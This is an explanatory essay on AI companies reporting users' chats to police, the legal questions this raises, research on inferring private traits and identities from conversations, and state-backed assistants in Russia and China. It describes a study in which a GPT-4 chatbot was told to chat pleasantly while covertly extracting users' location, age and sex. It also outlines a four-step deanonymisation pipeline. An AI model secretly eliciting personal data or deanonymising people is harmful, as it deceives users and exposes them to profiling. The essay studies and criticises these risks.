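The company did report a user in Strasbourg. On 3 April 2026 RAID, a French police tactical unit, arrested a 37-year-old man who had told ChatGPT that he wanted a gun to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or France's domestic intelligence service. The police found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities hospitalised him against his will.

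Ground News' *37-year-old man attacks intelligence agents via ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI told the FBI about the exchange, and that the FBI alerted France through Pharos, the French portal for reporting illegal online content. Particle News credits the FBI with detecting the exchange, but Ground News' account is more plausible because other OpenAI referrals have also gone through the FBI.

The man in Strasbourg may have needed help, and nobody can know what he would have done, so the case was not clearly a false alarm. But a tactical unit went to the home of a mentally ill man because of what he had typed, and such visits can go badly wrong.

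A Florida case is the best argument for referrals. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup. He went on to threaten in his messages to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, where a deputy thought they read like rehearsal and planning. These details come from IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report.

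The police then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of threatening messages that Zhou had sent her directly. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation with no prison term. So the evidence against him did not depend on ChatGPT alone, and a real person was in danger. But he had told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month, and The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* dates that conversation to March. If that is right, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office saw his ChatGPT messages.

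Another Florida case is harder to judge. In September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law on threats of mass shootings. Constantin recounts that, according to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary". People write terrible things in diaries without meaning to act on them, but most people who read her messages would worry about the new gun.

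In Zhou's case the deputies received only his side of the conversation. The lawyer for a Brazilian farmer complains that the same happened in the farmer's case. After OpenAI tipped off the FBI, Brazilian police accused the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody. Without the assistant's replies, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a user was planning something, writing fiction or following the chatbot's suggestions. The replies can also embarrass the company, as they have in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

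### Error rates

We cannot tell from these cases how often referrals are wrong. OpenAI chose the Brazilian case as one of two news stories to link to as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. Journalists find other cases through arrests and court files, so they seldom hear about a referral that ended with police talking to someone at home and making no arrest. Threats that a company missed become known only if somebody attacks.

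To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to know what happened after all of the 200 or so referrals and have a sample of the conversations that reviewers dismissed. Even then, they could not be sure which of the people the police stopped would have acted. Because real attackers are so rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people, and reviewers have to identify the dangerous ones. Two hundred referrals in three months is very few for a service as large as ChatGPT, which suggests a high threshold, but the reviewers could still be picking the wrong people.

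### Should the law require reports?

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that in June 2025, OpenAI's software had already found the account and some of the people reviewing it reportedly wanted to call the police. A duty would have taken the decision away from managers. Therapists in California have had a similar duty since 1976, when the state's supreme court held in *Tarasoff* that they must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Altman has argued that conversations with ChatGPT deserve the kind of privacy people have with a therapist. If so, similar exceptions could reasonably apply.

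However, a therapist listens to a few dozen patients and knows them, whereas an AI company can find dangerous users only by running software over what all its users write, including novelists, frightened people and lawyers. Futurism quoted Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, who worried that criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes, could not safely use a system that might report them.

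The definition of danger can also widen. OpenAI, for understandable reasons, no longer requires a target, means and timing before it reports a user, and Anthropic's policy covers danger to property. A government could add extremism or unlawful protest to the grounds for reporting, in much the same way that the NSA's watch lists grew. The companies would only have to give their classifiers new instructions.

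A law could require companies to report threats they come across without requiring them to look for any. US law already does this for child sexual abuse material. Providers must report what they find, but the statute expressly does not make them search for it. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life and bars general duties to monitor users, though it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

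This kind of duty is more defensible, but it creates awkward incentives. A company could check fewer chats so that it has less to report, while one that feared fines might report every doubtful case. Lawmakers could prevent companies from checking less by requiring them to scan chats. That would effectively outlaw assistants built so that the provider cannot read the chats, and in the United States it would also raise a constitutional problem.

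### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that federal agents did not need a warrant to look at white powder that a courier's employees had found when they opened a damaged parcel. OpenAI's scanning is presumably also a private search, since the company chose to do it and has its own reasons for wanting violent users off its service.

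The answer changes if the government requires or encourages the search. In *Skinner* (1989) the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways gave their workers under federal rules. It did so even for tests that the rules merely allowed, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. The Fourth Amendment would very likely also apply if a statute ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for threats. The government would then be searching everyone's conversations without a warrant or any suspicion.

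The Court might still uphold such a law. It upheld the railway tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents, not to gather evidence for prosecutions. But in 2001 it ruled against a public hospital in South Carolina that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and passed the results to the police. Scanning conversations to alert the police looks more like the hospital's scheme, although a government would stress that it hoped to save lives.

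*United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court decision, shows how a reporting system can raise Fourth Amendment problems even when the company is private. AOL's filter stopped an email because one of its four attachments matched the digital fingerprint of a known child-abuse image. AOL forwarded the email, unopened, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as the law required. An analyst there opened the message and all four attachments.

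Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion. He held that the center, nominally a private charity, was part of the government because Congress had given it special duties and powers in law enforcement, and that even if it was not part of the government, it had acted as the government's agent. He also held that the analyst had conducted a new search, because AOL's software had matched one image, while she had read the email and looked at three attachments that nobody had examined. The courts later let prosecutors use the evidence under the good-faith exception.

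*Ackerman* does not make a company part of the government merely because it has to report what it finds. Courts have generally treated providers that scan by choice as private. But the more a statute dictates what providers must look for, how they must look, and whom they must tell, the weaker the case for treating them as private becomes.

The ruling also matters for voluntary referrals. If an OpenAI reviewer has read a threat, the police can probably read the same passage without a warrant. It is less clear whether they can read two months of messages, as in Zhou's case, if the reviewer looked at only some of them. An emergency might excuse reading the rest. Before ruling against the police, a court would also have to accept that users have a constitutional interest in their chats, which seems more likely since *Chatrie*. If a law meant to stop killers required companies to scan chats,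 a defendant could challenge the first flag as well as everything the police read afterwards, which could make some killers harder to convict.

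## Experiments on what can be inferred from conversations

AI companies' reviewers look for threats that users state explicitly, but a government that wanted to profile people would also care about facts they never stated, such as how they vote or whether they are ill. Researchers have measured how well language models can infer such facts, first from public forum posts and more recently from real ChatGPT histories.

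### Guessing facts about Reddit users

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first thorough test. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers read the profiles and recorded whichever of eight facts they could find about each author: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The team then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each fact.

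GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched the human readers' answer with its first guess 85.5 per cent of the time, and with one of its three guesses 95.2 per cent of the time. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and worst on income (63 per cent). The human readers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while GPT-4 had only the text. In one example, GPT-4 named Melbourne from a complaint about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

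The two readers needed 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20.

The 85.5 per cent figure measures agreement with human readers, who never checked their answers with the Reddit users. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and scored the models only on facts that the readers felt quite certain about. A random person's comments would often contain no clues for a model to use.

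Staab and colleagues also tested a commercial anonymiser that removed names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent without the anonymiser. In a simulation, they told a GPT-4 chatbot to chat pleasantly while secretly trying to learn where the user lived, their age and their sex. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these things. The chatbot guessed correctly 59 per cent of the time. Whoever runs an assistant can make it ask for information, so they are not limited to what people happened to write, as an official reading old logs would be.

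### What people tell ChatGPT

Reddit users write for strangers. To learn what people write in private, researchers have paid ChatGPT users to export their histories and donate them.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined 138,000 conversations donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries. It found personal data in 35 per cent of the conversations. Health was the most common topic, at 10 per cent, followed by finance at 9 per cent. Mental health made up nearly 6 per cent. The donors were keen users, because the study required at least 100 conversations from each. GPT-4o labelled the data, and its labels for personal data were right 79 per cent of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand.

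A second collection contains 1.24 million messages from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them, most often about work, education, habits or mood. Only 1.5 per cent of the messages with personal information revealed a political view, or about one in 200 of all messages. An official looking for critics of the government would therefore find few outright declarations of opposition in logs like these.

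Health comes up much more often. In the same collection, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health data in 21 per cent of 179,057 conversations. It rated 3.6 per cent of all the conversations as high or extreme privacy risks because of details such as a stigmatised illness or a precise location.

They also examined the notes ChatGPT saves in its memory. ChatGPT had saved more than 95 per cent of these without being asked, judging by a search for phrases like "remember this" in the messages just before. The notes tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. If ChatGPT did this with the man who had a lump in his neck, an official who read only the memory might conclude that he had a thyroid disease when he had only worried about one.

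All these donors volunteered, so people with the most to hide are probably missing. But *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, a collection of conversations with a free chatbot whose users knew in advance that their chats would be shared.

### What a model can infer after the disclosures are gone

Zaman and Garimella next removed the messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the remaining messages from 1,057 donors to Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, and compared its guesses with what the donors had said about themselves. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine what share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group.

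Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional machine-learning program scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so Llama was barely better than it on age.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to label people who asked technical questions as male and Western, fluent English speakers as American, and anyone with up-to-date interests as young. It labelled nearly half the women as men and placed about half the Pakistanis in other countries. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. If a police force used such a model, the errors would mostly affect particular groups.

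A government can usually tell someone's country from their IP address, so it would care more about inferring their vote, religion and income. Zaman and Garimella tested how well these could be inferred for 212 Indian donors who had also handed over their Google and YouTube histories. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Trait | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
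| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Age | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses about voting, age and education, and search histories gave better guesses about the other traits. The study had only 212 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. For basic traits like these, conversation logs seem to add less than one might expect to the search records that police have been obtaining for years. The logs probably differ from search records mainly in what people write outright about their symptoms, debts and quarrels, and the researchers had deliberately removed some of that.

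Personality is also hard to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained small text classifiers on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three levels of each trait. The classifiers beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was about 60 per cent.

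### Political leaning and mental health

Americans' party loyalty is easier to guess. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used posts by 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and by 1,992 Reddit users. Reddit users do not state a party, so the researchers picked people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They asked GPT-4o to guess each person's party from posts on other subjects, such as religion, health, sport and music.

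Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test. GPT-4o scored 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit when the researchers used the posts it was most confident about. On single posts, where it was least confident, it did no better than chance. On Debate.org, posts about religion revealed nearly as much as posts about politics, while posts about music and fashion revealed much less. References to Taylor Swift or Tesla helped because both have become politically charged.

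These were committed partisans in a country with two main parties, split evenly between them. The Indian ChatGPT histories came from ordinary users in a country with a more complicated party system, and the score for voting preference was only 0.52. That score is probably a better guide to what a government could learn about a typical user's vote, although Llama 3.3 is well behind today's best models.

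*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used simulated conversations instead of real patients. Claude played the people described in 240 profiles from a US health survey, each in a chat with a GPT-based assistant, and was told to treat personal details as private. GPT then read each conversation and tried to recover 21 facts from the profile. It attempted about nine facts per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. When it guessed about past or present mental health conditions, it was right 95 per cent of the time. It was less accurate on distress, choosing the correct level out of three 65 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

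The simulated patients revealed a mental health condition in 98 per cent of conversations, compared with 58 per cent in a set of real counselling transcripts, but they revealed their age and sex much less often than real clients did. The study therefore probably exaggerates how much a model could learn about someone's mental health and understates how easily it could learn their age and sex.

### From a conversation to a name

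OpenAI removed identifying details from the 20 million conversations it had to give the newspapers, and people also post online under pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify who wrote such text.

Researchers chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that their real names could be checked. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

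The researchers also built a method that works on larger collections, in four steps:

1. A model summarises each person's posts into a profile covering things like job, city and interests.
2. Software turns the profiles into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and finds the 100 or so most similar profiles in the other collection.
3. A model compares the candidates and picks the likeliest, and a stronger model checks that choice.
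4. A confidence score determines whether the system names anyone at all.

They used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When they set the threshold so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the true matches. An older technique, once used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

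People who link their accounts publicly are presumably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. Matching was also much harder with less information. Using only film discussions from two sets of Reddit forums, the method found 2.8 per cent of the matches at the same precision.

One test used partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of real interviews in which its AI interviewer asked 125 scientists how they used AI. The agent tried to name 33 who had described their past research, and the researchers judged nine of its answers right and two wrong. They could not fully verify these judgments, but the result suggests that removing names would not protect everyone in the newspapers' 20 million conversations, particularly people who described unusual work.

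A government that has a warrant or runs its own assistant would often already know the user's name. The method would be more useful to it for linking that person's conversations to anonymous posts elsewhere.

### How Clio sorts millions of conversations

Companies also want to know what people use their assistants for, without having staff read private chats. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. Claude first reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as what the user wanted, leaving out anything that identifies them. Software then groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards those with too few conversations or users, with a minimum of perhaps 50 conversations. A model grades the summary of each remaining cluster from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this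 kind of system. Clio also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for staff to browse.

An Anthropic employee might therefore learn that thousands of people had asked about unpaid loans, but not that the man with the lump was one of them. However, these protections are settings that an operator could change. An operator that kept the small clusters and the link from each description to the user's account would have an index of people by what they talk about. Nobody has shown that any company or government has done this. But Clio proves that a provider can already do the technically demanding part, which is to have a model read millions of conversations and sort them by meaning.

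### What it would cost to read everyone

Suppose 50 million people in one country each exchange 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day with an assistant, or about 1,500 English words. This estimate is fairly generous. Karnam and colleagues' donors averaged about four exchanges a day with ChatGPT, which would total 2,000 tokens if each exchange were 500 tokens long.

The total is 100 billion tokens a day. Assuming a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens to run, reading all of it would cost $10,000 a day, or under $4 million a year. The model's own notes would add to the cost, but many governments could pay even a hundred times as much, or $1 million a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need six minutes per user, so the same job would take 625,000 people working eight-hour days.

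Staab and colleagues spent about 4 cents per Reddit profile using GPT-4 in 2023. At that rate, profiling 50 million people once would cost about $2 million. Using Lermen and colleagues' agent on the same number of people would cost $50 million to $200 million, but an agency would presumably use it only on people a cheaper model had already picked out.

None of this includes the cost of getting the data. A state that has to fight a company in court for every account would spend far more on lawyers than on computing.

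### Half a million false alarms

Reading conversations cheaply is of little use if the results are wrong. Suppose the same government is looking for 500 people who are planning violence, and has a model that flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. No experiment described here comes close to that accuracy on a comparable task.

In a population of 50 million with 500 real targets, the model would flag 495 of the targets and 1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 500,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a real target. For nine in ten flagged people to be real targets, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

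A second test of the same quality would cut the false alarms to about 5,000, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. A model that rereads the same conversation will probably repeat the same mistakes, such as taking a novel or a bad joke literally.

Lermen and colleagues appear to have a way around this problem, because their system can decline to answer. They estimate that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system would still find 9 per cent of the matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed would be correct. That estimate looks shaky, because the system could wrongly match only about one in a million profiles that had no match, and the researchers tested it on just 5,000 such profiles. Even if it made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could be hundreds of times higher than one in a million.

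Half a million false alarms might make the scheme pointless for a government that must answer to courts. A one-in-a-thousand chance is far below probable cause, so no judge should grant a warrant based on a flag alone. Spending one day on each person would occupy about 2,300 officers for a year. Some of the innocent people would sue or talk to journalists.

A government that mainly wants to frighten people has less reason to care about errors. It can summon people for a warning, refuse them passports or inform their employers without proving anything. The people it wrongly flags still learn that someone is reading their conversations, and so do their friends, which may be enough to make many of them censor themselves. Errors still harm this government, because police waste time on loyal citizens and may turn some of them into opponents. People also have less reason to obey if it punishes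 them more or less at random.

When the targets are common, a larger share of the people flagged are flagged correctly. Suppose the government wants a list of its critics, and 5 million of the 50 million people qualify. The same model would correctly flag 4.95 million of them and wrongly flag 450,000 others, so 92 per cent of the list would be right. If the model were right about only 80 per cent of each group, which is closer to GPT-4o's accuracy on Reddit partisans, the list would contain 4 million critics and 9 million other people. That list would be useless as evidence, but it might be good enough for deciding whom to deny a government job. False alarms therefore protect people much less against crude political sorting of a whole population than against a hunt for a few terrorists.

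### Untested conditions

The experiments used donated histories, public posts or simulated chats. A security agency would have messier data, because family members share accounts and people invent characters. Role-play alone made up 6 per cent of conversations in Karnam and colleagues' collection. But an agency could check its guesses against tax, travel and telephone records, which no outside researcher could do. Its accuracy might therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

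The people in the donated histories had little reason to deceive a profiler. The closest thing to a test of evasion is *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), which asked 240 Americans to judge what a model could infer from short texts. They did little better than chance, and mostly failed when they tried to rewrite the texts to prevent the inference. But they were ordinary people with no training. Someone who feared arrest could invent a false age and city, use a borrowed account or avoid assistants altogether. Profiling might therefore work well on casual critics but badly on organised opponents, whom a government usually fears more.

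The biggest gap is between inferring traits and predicting actions. A model that can infer someone's age or political party from their messages may still be unable to predict whether they will attack a school or join a protest. To test this, researchers would need conversations from before the event and a record of who later acted. Violence is so rare that even a large collection would contain few cases, and OpenAI's reviewers misjudged the Tumbler Ridge killer although they could read her messages. Protests are far more common, and a government that held both conversation logs and phone-location records could test how well the logs predict who attends them. It would not have to publish the result.

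## State-backed assistants in Russia, China and elsewhere

A government spends far less to obtain people's conversations with AI assistants if the law already requires the companies that hold them to give its security services access. Russia and China both have such laws, and tens or hundreds of millions of people use their domestic assistants. South Korea, Ukraine and Malta are also promoting AI assistants, under very different arrangements.

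### Max, a messenger that is hard to refuse

Two Russian assistants, GigaChat and Alisa, work inside Max, a messenger that the Russian government wants to make the national standard. Max combines messages and calls with payments, identity checks and government services. VK, a state-controlled technology company, modelled it on China's WeChat, according to *Russia's MAX app*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab.

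Since 1 September 2025, new phones sold in Russia have had to come with the Max messenger app. Apple, Samsung and some other brands were still selling phones without it soon afterwards, according to *Russian lawmaker says new mandatory messenger app will not use AI* by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. Owners can delete Max, but it is getting harder to live without. The authorities ordered banks to stop writing to customers on WhatsApp and Telegram, a new law requires property managers to use Max to contact tenants, and officials have reportedly pressed schools, universities and public agencies to adopt it. The government blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and Telegram in April. Telegram's founder says about 65 million people in Russia still use Telegram every day through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a connection leads.

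Some people only pretend to comply. *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia's Messaging App Max* (Frenkel, 2026) describes fake copies of the app that show an error screen so employees can tell their bosses it won't start. Others keep Max on a second phone, and DFRLab cites reporting that some officials do this too.

Max, Russia's state-backed messaging app, lacks end-to-end encryption, which would let only the sender and recipient read a message. VK, the company that runs Max, can therefore read whatever people write. The app's "secret chats" only delete messages after a set time. InterSecLab, a digital security lab, found this after it spent nine weeks intercepting the app's traffic on real accounts before the phone encrypted it, and checked the results against the app's code. Meduza's *Russia's state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026)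 summarises the lab's report.

InterSecLab's main finding was that VK can switch on features in Max for one account without updating the app or changing anything the user sees. For example, it could start recording that user's actions in the app or send information about their identity to outside services. Max also uploads each user's whole address book, including the numbers of people who never signed up. Anyone who looks up a phone number can learn when its owner was last online, and the owner is not notified.

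These switches may explain why researchers disagree about what Max does. In April 2026 another group, RKS Global, found that Max sent VK a list of every app on the phone, according to Meduza's *You already know Russia's Max messenger spies on users* (2026). InterSecLab found a feature that could collect such a list, but it was inactive during the lab's tests. Both could be right, because VK may have turned the feature off between the two sets of tests or configured the test accounts differently.

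### SORM

Agencies outside VK may also be able to read data in Max. Russia's System for Operative Investigative Activities (SORM) requires telephone and internet companies to connect equipment to their networks that lets the Federal Security Service (FSB) obtain communications. DFRLab concludes that data in Max is "likely accessible" to the FSB and other authorised agencies. It infers this from Russian law and VK's position under it, not from direct evidence that FSB officers have read messages, but the inference seems safe.

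A US company that receives a warrant can read it, object to it and include it in the totals it reports. Russia's SORM interception system removes most of those opportunities. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about mobile phones, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law required a judge to authorise interception, but officers could connect directly to the network without showing the phone company the authorisation. The rules also prohibited logging interceptions, so supervisors had no records they could use to find unauthorised ones. The court ruled against Russia, which left its jurisdiction in 2022.

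### The assistants inside Max

The state-owned bank Sberbank develops GigaChat, which was part of the messenger Max by the summer of 2025, while Max was still in testing. That summer a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat for objective Russian-language media, and it listed several outlets that the government has labelled "foreign agents". Journalists at The Bell got similar answers. A day after they published their findings, GigaChat was recommending state news agencies instead, according to Meduza's *'Commitment to providing facts without bias'*. So Sberbank seems able to change politically awkward answers very quickly. But the users published these conversations themselves, so we can't infer from the episode whether anyone was reading other people's.

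The other assistant, Alisa, comes from Yandex, Russia's largest search company. It has also embarrassed its hosts, by advising people who asked about Max's security to use Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp, or to keep Max on a separate "maxphone" (Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia's state-backed Max messenger*). A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of how an app works, because it may only repeat what others have written online. InterSecLab's tests are much better evidence for the same point about encryption.

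When someone writes to GigaChat or Alisa inside Max, the message presumably passes through VK's servers before it reaches Sberbank or Yandex. If so, two companies, both subject to Russian law, could keep a copy. If someone uses Alisa in Yandex's own app, only Yandex would have a record.

Russian officials deny that Max is a surveillance tool. In 2025 Anton Nemkin, a member of parliament, called the idea that Max would use AI to denounce users "pure science fiction" and said there were "no technical capabilities or legal grounds" for it. The claim about technical capabilities is hard to believe, because VK can read the messages and a cheap language model can sort them by subject.

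Frenkel, who leads the technical side of the data team at the news outlet Mediazona, writes that neural networks already filter everything said on Max and pick out material for the security services. This is plausible, because no agency has enough staff to read it all, but he cites no document or test that shows it happening.

Frenkel's main argument is that rumours about Max distract people from this danger. Russians worry that the app tracks their location, though the authorities can already get that from phone masts. They also worry that it can get into other apps, which modern phones are designed to prevent. Some people panic about Max and ignore other Russian apps on the same phone, while others decide that surveillance is everywhere and stop taking precautions. He advises people to worry about what they write and say inside Max.

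This is sensible, but later tests make some of the rumours more plausible than they seemed in April. Frenkel wrote that Max had stopped sharing the results of its VPN checks, but InterSecLab found in September that every launch sent VK a report that included VPN activity, and that Max would not send messages until the user turned the VPN off. A list of installed apps reveals much less than access to their contents, but it would let VK see which users had Signal.

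The treason prosecutions that Frenkel mentions began on Telegram, where security services run bots that pose as recruiters for the Ukrainian side. People's replies to these bots became evidence. Security services could in principle use a chatbot that a person trusts in the same way, but neither Frenkel nor DFRLab describes a prosecution based on someone's conversation with GigaChat or Alisa.

### Russia's AI law

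Russia adopted its first AI law, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026. It covers models with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so it applies to practically any modern assistant. The law creates two special statuses for domestic models, "sovereign" and "national", according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes sovereign models from national ones. A Russian company must develop a sovereign model entirely by itself and be able to reproduce it from the start. It may build a national model on foreign open-source components, such as the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. A company counts as Russian if the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, controls more than half of its votes.

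Developers of either type must process users' queries and store the data in data centres inside Russia that belong to Russian companies. The models must also comply with Russian law and "traditional" moral values, under a procedure the government has yet to set. In return, developers get state support and easier access to datasets, and may train on copyrighted works without asking permission. The obligations begin on 1 March 2027.

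An earlier draft of 243-FZ would have banned cross-border AI services, but parliament passed a version without the ban after the president's council on civil law criticised the bill for contradicting the Civil Code. The law therefore does not stop Russians from using a foreign assistant at home. But the government can list sectors in which only sovereign or national models may operate. Models already in use in those sectors by March 2027 can stay until September 2032, as long as their data remains in Russia.

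Many countries want their citizens' data stored at home, partly to keep it from foreign intelligence agencies. A Russian's chats would be harder for an American agency to get from Yandex than from OpenAI, but easier for the FSB to get, and most people have more to fear from their own police than from another country's. Neither law firm's summary mentions a new power to read conversations, though the security services may not need one, given what existing interception law already allows.

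### Alisa on every new phone

The government has also been working on how to distribute these models. Early in 2026 officials were considering requiring phone makers to install domestic AI, when about 7 per cent of smartphones sold in Russia came with an AI system, according to The Caspian Post's *Russia May Mandate Domestic AI on Devices*. At the end of July the cabinet approved a list of 40 programs that must be preinstalled on devices sold from 1 January 2027. The list includes Max, and Alisa replaces VK's assistant Marusya (Российская газета's *Кабмин утвердил перечень приложений, обязательных для предустановки в 2027 году* (2026)).

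Enforcement may be patchy. Вильтовский points out in *В России утвердили обязательные для предустановки приложения на 2027 год* that VK's apps have disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores, so it is unclear how makers of phones that use those stores would comply.

The September argument was over a further draft that would give a preinstalled "system assistant" special treatment. The newspaper *Kommersant* obtained the text, and Открытые системы's *Предустановку «Алисы AI» сделают обязательной* (2026) summarises it. The assistant would have to contain a model with sovereign or national status. Users could not remove it, a restriction that currently applies only to the Russian app store RuStore. It would also receive "all special permissions", including background updates, notifications and voice activation.

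If both rules take effect as drafted, every new phone would come with an assistant that its owner could not delete and whose queries had to be processed in Russia. Nobody would have to use it, but many people will use whatever is already there, and an assistant that opens at a spoken word is easier to use than one they have to find and install. Yandex says Alisa had 41 million weekly users by September, five times as many as a year earlier.

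It is less clear how much Alisa could see of what people do elsewhere on the phone. An August version of the draft referred to an assistant with access to "system functions, applications, notifications, authorization, and hardware capabilities". One of *Kommersant*'s sources expected this to include banking apps, according to Meduza's *Yandex's AI assistant could gain expanded permissions on mobile devices* (2026). Yandex's head of security for Alisa, Boris Ryutin, denied that it gets unlimited access to user data or any access to banking apps (Ведомости's *В «Яндексе» опровергли наличие у «Алисы» полного доступа к данным пользователей* (2026)). Even without access to banking apps, an assistant that could read notifications would see a good deal, because banks and messengers often include the content of their messages in notifications.

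Accounts also conflict on whether users could delete Alisa. According to AndroidInsider.ru's *Алису AI сделают неудаляемой на смартфонах* (2026), the ministry responsible says using Alisa would be voluntary, and Yandex says the draft doesn't ban removing it. *Kommersant*'s account of the wording contradicts Yandex but not necessarily the ministry, since an app that can't be deleted can still be optional to use. The ministry took the August draft off its website to revise it and was still discussing the text with the industry at the end of September.

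### What China requires of chatbot companies

No Chinese assistant is equivalent to Max. Private companies run Doubao, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, and people can choose between them or use none. More than 600 million people in China had used generative AI by late 2025. But all the companies work under the same rules, and the government blocks the main American alternatives.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security. They also give users some privacy by barring providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or passing the user's input to others. But a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must warn or restrict the user, save the records and report to the authorities.

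OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to report a threat, but Chinese companies are legally required to report any illegal activity. In China, that can include calling for an end to one-party rule, which can bring a prison sentence. There is no public information on how strictly companies follow this requirement with private chats.

Chinese chatbots usually require users to enter a code sent to a mobile phone, often one with a mainland number. Each mainland number is tied to its owner's identity card, so a company that knows only a user's number can still help the police identify that user.

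The state's powers to demand data come from several broader laws. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state-security agencies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The Data Security Law requires investigators to follow "strict approval procedures" when they collect data, but the authorities can grant that approval themselves, without an independent judge. A Chinese company that considered a demand excessive would have no court hearing comparable to the one in which Google contested a demand for its users' queries in 2006.

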